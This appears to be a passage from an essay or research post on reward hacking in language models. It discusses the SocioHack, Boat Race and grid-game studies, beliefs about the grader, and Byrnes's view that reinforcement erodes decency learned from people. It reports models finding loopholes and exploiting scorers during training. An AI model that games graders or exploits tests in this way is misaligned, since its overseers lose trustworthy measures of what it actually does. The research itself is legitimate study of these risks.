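One reader objected that some bits matter much more than others. Most of what a model learns from text is facts, such as what a bakery is known for, while its goals and habits of reasoning might take up very little information yet determine how it behaves. The DeepSeek pair supports this objection. The increase from 0.6% to 13.9% is only about 4.5 bits, tiny beside 322, but it makes exploits 23 times as common. Byrnes replied that imitation shapes goals too. A model that has only learned to predict text may already continue "I'm cold" with a plan to put on a coat.

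The training studies suggest that models get many of their ideas for exploits from imitation, while reinforcement affects how often they use them. In SocioHack, the untrained model could already produce most of the loopholes that the trained model found. In Boat Race, the smaller models fell into the loop only after reinforcement. Højmark and colleagues likewise found that beliefs about the grader had a larger effect on a model late in its reinforcement learning than earlier on. Imitation of people who cheat could explain some cheating by language models, but not these changes during training.

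Byrnes considers it a bad sign that a comparatively small amount of reinforcement already causes such problems in language models. Developers are using more of it, and he expects it to gradually dilute the decency that models learned from people. A reader of the first essay suggested that an agent built on imitation might keep human-like goals even as it became better at pursuing them. Byrnes thinks this would not last if the agent kept learning for a long time, because whatever process selected its new knowledge and plans would eventually influence it more than the human text it first learned from.

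Language models are therefore relevant evidence, but their cheating rates don't directly show how often a planner that learns mainly by reinforcement would cheat. A language model starts out with concepts of tests, graders and loopholes, so it can come up with exploits that such a planner might take a long time to discover. This would make it cheat more than the planner. But it has also learned from people that cheating is wrong, which the planner might never learn, and that would make it cheat less.

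These studies also provide little evidence on whether more planning leads to more exploitation, because hardly any of them varied how much a model could think while keeping the task and the scorer fixed. In one small comparison that did, from the grid games, the untrained GPT-5-mini had a hidden score in Boat Race of 12.7 at medium reasoning effort and 21.2 at high. It raced better at the higher setting, but racing in this game earns at least as much reward as the loop, so a planner that pursued only the reward could have improved in the same way.
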